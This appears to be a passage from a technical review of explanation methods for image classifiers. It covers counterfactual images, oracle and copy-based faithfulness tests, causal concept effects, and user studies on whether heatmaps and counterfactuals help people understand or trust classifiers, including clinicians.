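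| Network explained | Target accuracy | Oracle target accuracy | Target accuracy, no cone projection | Oracle target accuracy, no cone projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UNet, trained on noisy images | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin Transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
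| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

For the first four networks, the method changed the label at least 90% of the time, but in 12 of the 16 pairings the oracle assigned the target class to fewer than half of the images. The robust network's label was harder to change and required larger visible changes to the image, but the oracles usually gave the image the same new label.

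The oracles also make mistakes. AlexNet classifies 63% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and the robust network 58%, so even perfect pictures of leopards might not score close to 100%.

SimCLR, which learns most of its features without labels, did badly. Its target accuracy rose when Väth and colleagues removed the cone projection, perhaps because its gradients pointed in such different directions from the robust classifier's that a compromise between them helped neither. Almost every network did worse when the target class was very different from the original class. For targets as distant as pizza is from a cheetah, ConvNeXt's target accuracy fell from 95% to 72%, and its oracle scores fell to between 12% and 23%.

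The most revealing case is the network with random weights, which serves as a control, as randomised networks do in tests of heatmaps. It has learned nothing about leopards, so its gradients can't help to draw one. As expected, it never gave an image the target label, but the oracles classified 14% to 23% of the images as the target class. The leopards came from the robust classifier, and almost none appeared without cone projection.

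This would not have shown up in the usual quality scores. The LPIPS distance from the original photographs was 0.26 for the random network, the lowest of all seven. Its FID was 1.18, almost the same as the 1.16 for the trained AlexNet.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the explained classifier doesn't label as the target class. This would remove every image made for the random network. But an image would still pass if a leopard's spots came from the robust classifier while a faint pattern from the explained classifier's own gradient changed the label.

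Some evidence suggests that trained classifiers have this problem too. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* compares DVCE's images with ones guided by the robust classifier alone, and finds that leaving out the classifier being explained makes little visible difference. The comparison uses a few selected examples, but the finding is mathematically plausible. Each gradient has almost 200,000 values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. The wide angles in DVCE are therefore roughly what one would expect if the two classifiers' gradients were largely unrelated.

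### Two readings of a low oracle score

Suppose AlexNet labels an edited cheetah "leopard" and the oracles disagree. The method may have failed by finding meaningless speckle, or it may have worked by exposing a network that relies on something most people would not count as part of a leopard. Väth and colleagues favour the second reading, arguing that low oracle scores should reduce trust in the classifiers and shouldn't count against the method.

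Their own results show that this explanation is incomplete. Removing the cone projection lowered ConvNeXt's oracle scores from 28–54% to 1–20%, although ConvNeXt had not changed. The scores therefore depend heavily on the method, and the higher ones may owe more to the robust classifier than to ConvNeXt. Attributing a low score to the classifier being explained would require identifying the feature it relies on and showing that the same feature changes its label on other images.

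A high oracle score is also ambiguous, because the oracles were trained on the same dataset as the classifier and may have learned the same shortcuts. If the classifier and the oracle both use cliffs to recognise cormorants, both will classify an auklet on a cliff as a cormorant. ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer agreed with each other more than with most of the other oracles. That may be because they are the two most accurate networks in the study, or because they learned some of the same shortcuts.

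Part of the difficulty is whether to call these images counterfactuals or adversarial examples. Väth and colleagues follow Freiesleben in calling an image adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong. Freiesleben supports this with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. No image can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples, but a search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual for the 3. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore can't be the same thing.

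The argument works, but an image can be adversarial under this definition and still be a good explanation. For example, a classifier that uses the background as a shortcut may call an auklet a cormorant when someone moves it from the water to a cliff. Because the classifier is wrong, the image counts as adversarial if it is close enough to the original, even though it may be the most useful explanation available. Freiesleben accepts that misclassified counterfactuals can be desirable when the aim is to find bugs.

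Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. They imagine explaining a network's output by the values of its inner units. In their example, the label was "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps had a value of 0.32, and the label would have been "car" if the value had been 0.87. They admit that the example is contrived. Few units have such a clear meaning, and researchers have found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

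A generator can make an explanation readable because some of its settings control features people can name, such as the size of a cat's pupils. But the generator learned these features, and the classifier may not use them. People can't tell whether the classifier uses them just by looking at the picture.

Adversarial examples can also occur when the inputs are meaningful to people. Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who fools the system and gets the loan by falsely reporting that she has two more pets than she does.

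There is no clear mathematical boundary between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart the methods' solutions can be.

### Testing the image on a copy of the classifier

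Bender and colleagues replace the independent oracle with a copy of the classifier. They train a new network to imitate the original, starting from different random weights, and calculate the non-adversarial rate:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped in the original}}}$$

Because the copy is trained to imitate the original, it should inherit the original's shortcuts. This makes it better than an oracle for judging faithfulness. If the original relies on cliffs, putting an auklet on a cliff should change the copy's label too, whereas an oracle that ignores cliffs would reject the image.

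Bender and colleagues ran the test with the planted copyright tag on two classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives the share of all attempts that changed both labels:

| Method | Flip rate, ResNet-18 | NA, ResNet-18 | Both labels changed | Flip rate, transformer | NA, transformer | Both labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
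| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% | 90.0% | 15.6% | 14% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% | 75.0% | 10.7% | 8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 42% |

The combined figure is useful because the non-adversarial rate excludes failed attempts. On the computer-drawn squares, ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate but changed only 3.4% of the labels.

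SCE's lead is large on the ResNet-18 and smaller on the transformer. Part of that lead may arise because SCE uses a copy in its own search, and images that suit one copy are probably more likely to suit another.

This doesn't seem to be the only reason for SCE's success. When Bender and colleagues removed SCE's diffusion filter but kept its smoothed copy, the non-adversarial rate on the squares fell from 96% to 41%, so searching with a copy does not guarantee a high score. Counting failed attempts widens ACE's lead over SCE on faces without the tag. ACE changed both labels in 97% of attempts, while SCE did so in 75%, the lowest share of the four methods.

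The experiment without the smoothed copy doesn't show how much the copy contributes, because SCE changed too few labels on the squares to give a meaningful rate. A fairer comparison would use the same copy in the ACE and DiME searches.

Bender and colleagues also measure fidelity without a copy. They divide the rate at which the counterfactuals change the classifier's dominant feature by the rate at which that feature really dominates. On the squares, where the classifier had learned to use the background, SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. This is better evidence for SCE, although the dataset is very simple.

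A high non-adversarial rate can't rule out adversarial examples, because an adversarial example often works on several networks trained for the same task. Attackers exploit this by preparing an attack on a substitute network. Freiesleben considers substitutes more questionable for explanations, where faithfulness to the original matters more. SCE partly addresses this objection by checking the original classifier after each step.

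A low rate suggests that the edit exploits a peculiarity of one network, but if a hospital uses that network, its peculiarities affect patients. Whether an explanation should include them depends on whether the user wants to know how the network generally behaves or everything that can change its output.

### Several edits for the same label

Suppose a classifier returns "Crested Auklet" only when it detects both an orange beak and water, and otherwise returns "Red Faced Cormorant". Either changing the beak or replacing the water with a cliff flips the label from "Crested Auklet" to "Red Faced Cormorant", so both edits are correct counterfactuals.

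Suppose the generator redraws beaks more easily than backgrounds, so it always returns an image with an edited beak. The edit will flip the classifier's label, and the oracles and the copy may well assign the new label too, because the classifier really does use the beak. But the user will never learn that the classifier also uses the water. A generator can therefore bias an explanation without adding anything false, by determining which of several true explanations the user sees.

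One prediction can have several equally good explanations, which Freiesleben calls the "Rashomon effect". Some researchers propose showing people several counterfactuals, while others would select one by its relevance to the user. Freiesleben considers it an open question how many to show, and which ones.

Running the method again with different random noise is the easiest way to get more counterfactuals. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* shows that five runs on the same photograph can add or remove different features, and recommends using several runs. But all five use the same generator, so they may miss the same possible changes. The paper also warns that social biases in large diffusion models could carry over into the explanations.

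SCE instead blocks the changes it has already used. For one smiling face, it produced two edits that changed the label. One put heavy make-up over the smile, and the other added a black outline around the face but left the smile untouched. For a classifier of blond hair, it changed either the hair colour or features associated with being male or female. Someone who saw only the hair-colour edit would think that the classifier relied on hair colour alone.

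Kelly and colleagues looked for generator bias by measuring the distances between counterfactuals for different patients. On brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, the counterfactuals from a GAN were much more alike than the original images, as if it had applied nearly the same transformation to every patient. A diffusion model showed a similar tendency on skin lesions, but its brain scans were more varied than the originals. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut, and add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse. The distances alone aren't enough to separate these causes, because a classifier that responds to one simple pattern would also lead a generator to keep producing that pattern.

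Generators can also make changes that have no effect on the label. Freiesleben illustrates this with two altered loan applications that both succeed and differ only in the applicant's gender. If gender makes no difference to the model, the application that keeps the applicant's original gender is the closer counterfactual. An applicant who sees only the other one may conclude that gender mattered.

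One can test whether each change in a counterfactual image was needed to flip the label by undoing the changes one at a time and running the classifier again. If the edited bird has a new beak and a new background, and restoring the old background leaves the label at "cormorant", the background change wasn't needed. The background may still matter to the classifier, because changing it alone might also have flipped the label.

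### Counterfactuals that match what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues propose a stricter standard than whether a counterfactual changes the label. They call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles real images from the target class, and faithful if it resembles what the classifier has learned about that class, even if the result looks unrealistic.

To get such samples from an ordinary classifier, they treat its logits as if they described how common different images are:

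$$p_\theta(x \mid c') \propto e^{z_{c'}(x)}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $z_{c'}(x)$ the logit of the target class for image $x$. The software starts from random values and takes many small steps that raise this logit, adding a little noise at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from the images this process produces.

Their method, ECCCo, doesn't need a generator. It searches for a nearby input with the target label, a high target logit and low uncertainty:

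$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; L(\tilde{x}, c') + \lambda_1 d(x, \tilde{x}) - \lambda_2 z_{c'}(\tilde{x}) + \lambda_3 \Omega(\tilde{x})$$

where $L$ is low when the classifier gives $\tilde{x}$ the target label, and $\Omega$ is high when several labels remain reasonable candidates.

A faithful method should produce unrealistic counterfactuals for a network that hasn't learned what realistic data look like, whereas a generator would hide the problem. ECCCo behaved as intended on a dataset of Californian house prices. For networks that had also learned to generate realistic data, its counterfactuals were closer to real examples than those of the plain search, with an average distance of 0.69 against 0.99. For ordinary networks, they were further away, at 1.94 against 1.13.

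The evidence on images is weaker. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, the unfaithfulness score was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for the plain search and 0.248 for the method with a generator. For a convolutional network, all three scores were between 0.248 and 0.249. The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo is designed to raise the same logit that is used to generate the reference samples.

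A deeper problem is that this definition of faithfulness depends partly on properties of the logits that never affect a label. For example, two networks could be identical except that the second adds ten times the image's average brightness to every logit. The addition cancels out in the softmax, so both networks give every image the same probabilities. But samples from the second network would be much brighter, so the definition would require brighter counterfactuals for it.

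### Attributes that occur together

Correlated attributes make it especially hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's. If most cormorants in the training photographs are on cliffs, a generator may learn to draw the cliff whenever it draws a cormorant's beak. When the classifier's label then changes, the picture doesn't show whether the beak or the cliff caused the change.

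*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by changing one concept at a time over many images. Its example is a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. An explanation based on correlations might suggest that a classifier uses cars to recognise bicycles. Testing this means removing the cars, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the score for "bicycle" changes.

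The causal concept effect is the average size of that change:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

where $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $g$ is the process that produces the images. The word *do* means that somebody sets the concept deliberately. Simply comparing photographs that happen to have cars with photographs that don't would bring the correlation back in.

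One test of the idea used drawings of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one version of the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore colour, and recolouring the bars did not change its predictions, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a standard explanation method that scores how strongly a concept is associated with a class inside the network, still gave colour a score of 1.0, wrongly indicating that the network used it as a shortcut.

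The causal concept effect describes a classifier's average behaviour, so it can't explain why a particular image got its label. It can also miss effects that cancel out. If cars raised the bicycle score in half of the photographs and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect would be zero. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

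Making the edits is harder. Software can recolour a bar exactly, but removing a car from a street means inventing what was behind it. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a type of generator, to draw each image with and without the concept. They acknowledge that the autoencoder can learn the same correlations and, for example, add cars when asked for bicycles.

Suppose the classifier ignores cars and gives "bicycle" an average probability of 0.9 when a bicycle is present and 0.1 when it isn't. If the generator removes cars from pictures that contain both, but also deletes the bicycle in half of them, the average without cars falls to 0.5. The measured effect of cars is 0.4, all of it due to the generator. Testing the generator on drawings with a known answer can give some reassurance, but it can't show that the generator separates the same concepts properly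 in real street scenes.

Real photographs can test a classifier without involving a generator. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, generated images suggested that a ResNet-50 failed to recognise young bald eagles because they lack the adults' white heads, and that it confused painted wooden spoons with maracas. An image-editing model often couldn't follow instructions to produce more examples, so the researchers collected 50 photographs of each from the internet. The network misclassified 88% of the eagles and 74% of the spoons. The photographs confirm that the errors are common, but not that the missing white head causes the eagle errors, because young bald eagles also differ from adults in the rest of their plumage.

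## What the explanations do for people

Even a faithful explanation is no use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it, so some researchers have tested explanations on people. Some experiments use explanations to teach people the classifier's task, such as telling two bird species apart. Others test whether explanations help people understand the classifier, for example by measuring how well they predict its labels or notice its mistakes.

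When explanations teach people to classify images themselves, that is not evidence that the people understand the classifier. A field guide can teach someone to recognise auklets without containing any information about a neural network. If a classifier relies on the water around auklets, a heatmap that wrongly highlights the beak could make someone better at recognising auklets but worse at predicting the classifier's output. A faithful heatmap would highlight the water and could have the opposite effect.

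### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues taught people to distinguish pairs of bird species, labeled Alpha and Bravo. In each session, a participant classified nine training photographs with an example of each species on the screen, then five test photographs from memory. When participants made a mistake in training, in one version they learned only that the answer was wrong. In the other two, they also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap or the pair of regions chosen by the region-replacement search.

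The main experiment had 26 graduate students in machine learning, who each completed about six sessions. A smaller one had nine people who knew nothing about machine learning. The table gives their accuracy on the test photographs:

| Feedback after a mistake | Graduate students | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.09% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% | Not tested |
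| Counterfactual regions | 78.77% | 72.4% |

Goyal and colleagues report that counterfactual regions helped the graduate students more than no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, and more than Grad-CAM at 51%. Researchers usually require 95%. If the explanations made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large about 13% and 49% of the time, respectively. The experiment is weak evidence that the regions helped, and almost no evidence that they helped more than a heatmap. Goyal and colleagues call for further study of the comparison with heatmaps. The novices' results point in the same direction, but nine people are too few to be conclusive.

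The effect may have been hard to detect because participants saw explanations only after mistakes. Someone who classified 70% of the training photographs correctly would have seen about three explanations in a session.

Wang and Vasconcelos nevertheless call this feedback "much more effective" than telling people whether they were right. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) is more cautious, noting the low confidence levels.

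Wang and Vasconcelos ran their own teaching experiment with SCOUT, which highlights regions that distinguish two classes. They darkened the rest of each photograph so that learners could not use clues from it. The learners had to tell the hooded warbler from the Kentucky warbler, which differ in more than colour. In a first test, they all answered "Don't know" to every photograph. They then studied ten pairs of photographs and classified 20 more.

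Learners averaged 95% after studying SCOUT's regions, compared with 77% for those who studied the whole bird photographs and 60% for those who studied randomly placed regions. The 18-percentage-point advantage over whole photographs is a better measure of SCOUT's effect than the 45-point rise from chance level that the paper presents. The effect is still large, but it comes from a single pair of species, and the paper does not report how many people took part.

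Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger test with 155 pairs of species and 25 paid online workers. They hid the species' names, because a name like "Red-headed Woodpecker" reveals the answer. The workers studied ten pairs of photographs with everything blurred except the regions that one of three methods selected, then classified ten test images. All three methods used the same photographs and classifier.

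| Method | Accuracy, random photographs | Accuracy, selected photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

The comparison is fair on the random photographs, where the new method led by 3.1 and 3.8 points. No group learned without explanations, so the results don't show how much any of the methods helped.

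The gap in the last column is much larger, 82.1% against 64.3%, because Vandenhende and colleagues picked photographs where their method matched body parts better than the other two did. They wanted to test whether matching matters to learners. The selection raised their own method's result by only 1.6 points but lowered that of the original search by 12.4, so most of the gap arose because people learned badly from mismatched regions. This is good evidence that matching parts helps people learn, but it is of little use for judging how much better the new method is on ordinary photographs.

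The experiment also shows that an explanation that teaches people better does not necessarily explain the classifier better. The workers studied only the first edit, taken from a single distractor image, so the new method differed from the original search only in preferring matching parts, a preference that comes from a separate network. People seem to have learned more about birds from explanations that depended less on the classifier.

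### Finding a planted bias

To test whether people understand a classifier, researchers need to know what it relies on. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) therefore used computer-drawn pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal is made of eight blocks, and the position of its legs determines whether it is a Peeky or a Stretchy. They also planted two biases in the training data. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. When it was clear, Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks.

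They then changed one attribute at a time to measure its effect on the trained classifier. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of the labels, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The background's effect had no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant, along with the animal's posture.

Participants rated each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactual images. The classifier was an invertible network, so shifting an image's features towards the other class and running the network backwards produced a new image without a separate generator. Another group saw visual concepts extracted from the network, each illustrated by images with highlighted regions. The comparison group saw no explanation, only 50 images sorted into five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.

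Of the 240 people who completed the study, 192 remained after Sixt and colleagues excluded those who had copied answers or misunderstood the task. The table shows the share of correct ratings:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
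| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All attributes | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures. They did help people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to spot in the sorted pictures. Some people in the study expected a relevant attribute to separate the animals perfectly, so a single blue Stretchy was enough to convince them that colour didn't matter. A counterfactual shows the colour changing within one animal, which avoids some of this confusion. (Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance, although they corrected for the number of tests.)

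The counterfactuals were less helpful on the background than on colour. They changed the background slightly, by about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. This was technically true, since changing the background did flip a few labels, but these people couldn't tell from the pictures that its effect was much weaker and less consistent than that of colour. This problem could be worse with a separate generator.

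The group that saw concepts did worse than chance. Like heatmaps, the highlighted regions couldn't separate colour, shape and posture, which all occupy the same part of the picture.

Finding a bias also doesn't guarantee that people act on it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Predicting the classifier's labels

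*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's labels for new images. The experiments had 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, when a heatmap could have given away the label without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

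One group studied only images and labels. Another saw maps, made without the classifier, of whatever stood out in each picture. This control tested whether any coloured map would help simply by making people pay more attention.

Colin and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, the classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which they chose because leaf shape doesn't separate them. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the wolf and fox tasks, the classifier had mislabelled half of the images shown, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict the classifier's label.

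The table gives the average of the accuracy results from the three rounds. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| What people studied with the labels | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
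| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the wolves, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. With the leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no heatmap. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what the classifier uses, and not just where it is. In the wolf task, a heatmap that highlights the snow is almost a complete explanation. In the fox task, the classifier may have used a detail such as the shape of the ears, which a heatmap can't show. To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar. This is only a correlation across three tasks, but it fits the results of Sixt and colleagues. Telling apart two similar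 species of seabird would presumably be more like the fox task than the wolf task.

The heatmaps that scored as most faithful on the deletion test were not the most useful to people. If anything, more faithful heatmaps tended to be slightly less useful. A good deletion score is therefore not enough to show that a heatmap will help anyone. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the deletion test measures it imperfectly and a faithful map can be too detailed for people to find the pattern.

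### Deciding whether to accept a label

Many people will use an explanation to decide whether a particular label is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 members of the public this task. Everyone saw a photograph, a ResNet-34 network's label for it and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. For comparison, one group saw a map of the most conspicuous object, made without the classifier, and another saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the photograph being judged.

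| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neither heatmap was significantly better than a map made without the classifier. People shown the nearest photographs did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM. A test of 11 machine-learning experts gave a similar result, with 76.7% for the six who saw the nearest photographs and 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM, but the groups were too small to prove much.

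On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the nearest photographs both made people significantly worse at judging whether the network's label was correct. The mix of images helps to explain this. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and mislabelled the rest, half of which were adversarial examples. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about two-thirds of the time, more often than any group that judged dogs.

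Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs, weighting each type of image by how common it is in practice. With this weighting, showing people the nearest photographs gave the best result on dogs, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepted a label whenever the network's confidence was high enough. On ImageNet, heatmaps raised people's accuracy from 84.8% with confidence scores alone to as much as 88.8%. An explanation's value therefore depends partly on how often the classifier is wrong. If it makes people accept more labels, both right and wrong, it helps when most labels are right and does harm when most are wrong.

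### Accepting wrong labels

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined this tendency directly in 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. In one task, people saw a photograph with one explanation and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people had to use the explanation rather than their own knowledge.

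With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people believed 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ImageNet photographs, they believed 70.8% of the correct ones and 55.2% of the wrong ones. If half of the bird predictions had been wrong, people's judgments would have been correct about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

In another task, people saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right about the bird and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked which class the classifier had predicted, people were right 53.6% of the time even for its mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, then, the maps helped people somewhat to identify its prediction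 but hardly at all to identify the bird.

This can happen even when the heatmaps are faithful. A faithful map of a mistake shows the evidence that led the classifier to the wrong class, and if that evidence is on the bird's head, the map will look reasonable. The map exposes the mistake only if the evidence is somewhere obviously irrelevant or the viewer knows enough about the birds to object.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities in detail, with ratings that can vary a lot from person to person. It also objects that HIVE hides some of the information used by prototype classifiers, which compare parts of an image with stored examples. These objections matter less for the Grad-CAM results, especially those from the task of choosing among four classes.

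A more important limitation is that HIVE had no group without explanations. Kim and colleagues argue that such a group would have had no basis for its answers, because the class names were hidden. Without that comparison, however, their results show how often people believe wrong predictions that come with explanations, but not whether the explanations made people more trusting.

Nguyen and colleagues made that comparison and found that people who saw Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation or the nearest photographs tended to accept more labels than those who saw only the network's confidence. People who saw the map of the conspicuous object tended to accept fewer. For adversarial images of dogs, adding any explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label. The heatmaps usually marked a broad area of the dog's body, which fits many breeds. The nearest photographs often showed a breed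 almost identical to the real one, such as a mountain dog in place of a Gordon setter, and people took the resemblance as confirmation of the label.

Automatic scores don't reveal these problems. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation above 0.22 between people's accuracy and any of three measures of how well a heatmap matches the object's position, including the pointing game. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between such measures and people's confidence in a prediction. Wang and Vasconcelos prefer automatic measures partly because experiments with people are cumbersome and hard to replicate. Such experiments can be inexpensive. One of the HIVE studies of Grad-CAM cost $70, although designing the study and building its interface takes much more work.

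### Newer studies and clinicians

Studies from 2025 and 2026 do little to confirm or overturn these findings, because many of them measure something else. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from the part of a photograph that a heatmap had selected. They then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and chose the clearest explanations. As in the pointing game, maps that neatly outline the object score well on both tasks. In *SketchXplain* (2026), 19 people thought aloud while identifying facial expressions from photographs, heatmaps and sketches. This can show which pictures make an expression easy to recognise, but not whether people understand the classifier.

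Earlier studies of generated counterfactuals often had the same limitation. Two of them tested whether the images were plausible. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people whether generated images looked realistic and whether they had meaningful features of the target class. Participants saw such features in 62% of the images from DVCE. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), ophthalmologists tried to pick out the generated scan from a set of three.

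Studies of clinicians are closer to real use, but many can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's diagnosis. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, first unaided and then with heatmaps. A heatmap for a collapsed lung shows both that the software has found one and where. Any improvement could come from the location, from the software's finding, or from looking at the X-ray a second time.

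*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) has a better design. Six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in three conditions: alone, with the AI's prediction and confidence, and with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the boxes. The study found that the model made screening faster and more accurate. However, three of the six ophthalmologists co-wrote the paper, and they knew which condition they were in.

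Clinicians may value a heatmap because it can save time by directing their attention, even if it doesn't help them judge whether the software is right. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, an interview study from 2026, doctors said heatmaps helped them locate single abnormalities on chest X-rays. They also said the software tended to report too many abnormalities, so some preferred to wait for a radiologist.

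The danger of over-trust is clearest when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

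| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital. The experiment also measured the effect of advice, not of explanations. A heatmap might have helped some radiologists notice that the suggestion rested on normal tissue. But a heatmap that marked even a slightly suspicious spot could have made the wrong suggestion more convincing, much as the nearest photographs did for dog breeds.

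## Finding and repairing shortcuts

An explanation can be useful even if nobody uses it to judge a particular label. If it reveals that a classifier relies on a shortcut, developers can retrain the classifier and measure whether it makes fewer errors. An explanation that looks convincing but has little to do with the classifier should fail this test, because retraining based on it wouldn't reduce errors.

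### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag on the scans, and the engineer hasn't been told about the tag.

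Researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut in one class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the shortcut, they counted the network as a shortcut network. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and every class.

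They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation test. The table shows the results for the tag:

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: shortcut network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
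| Hands: shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
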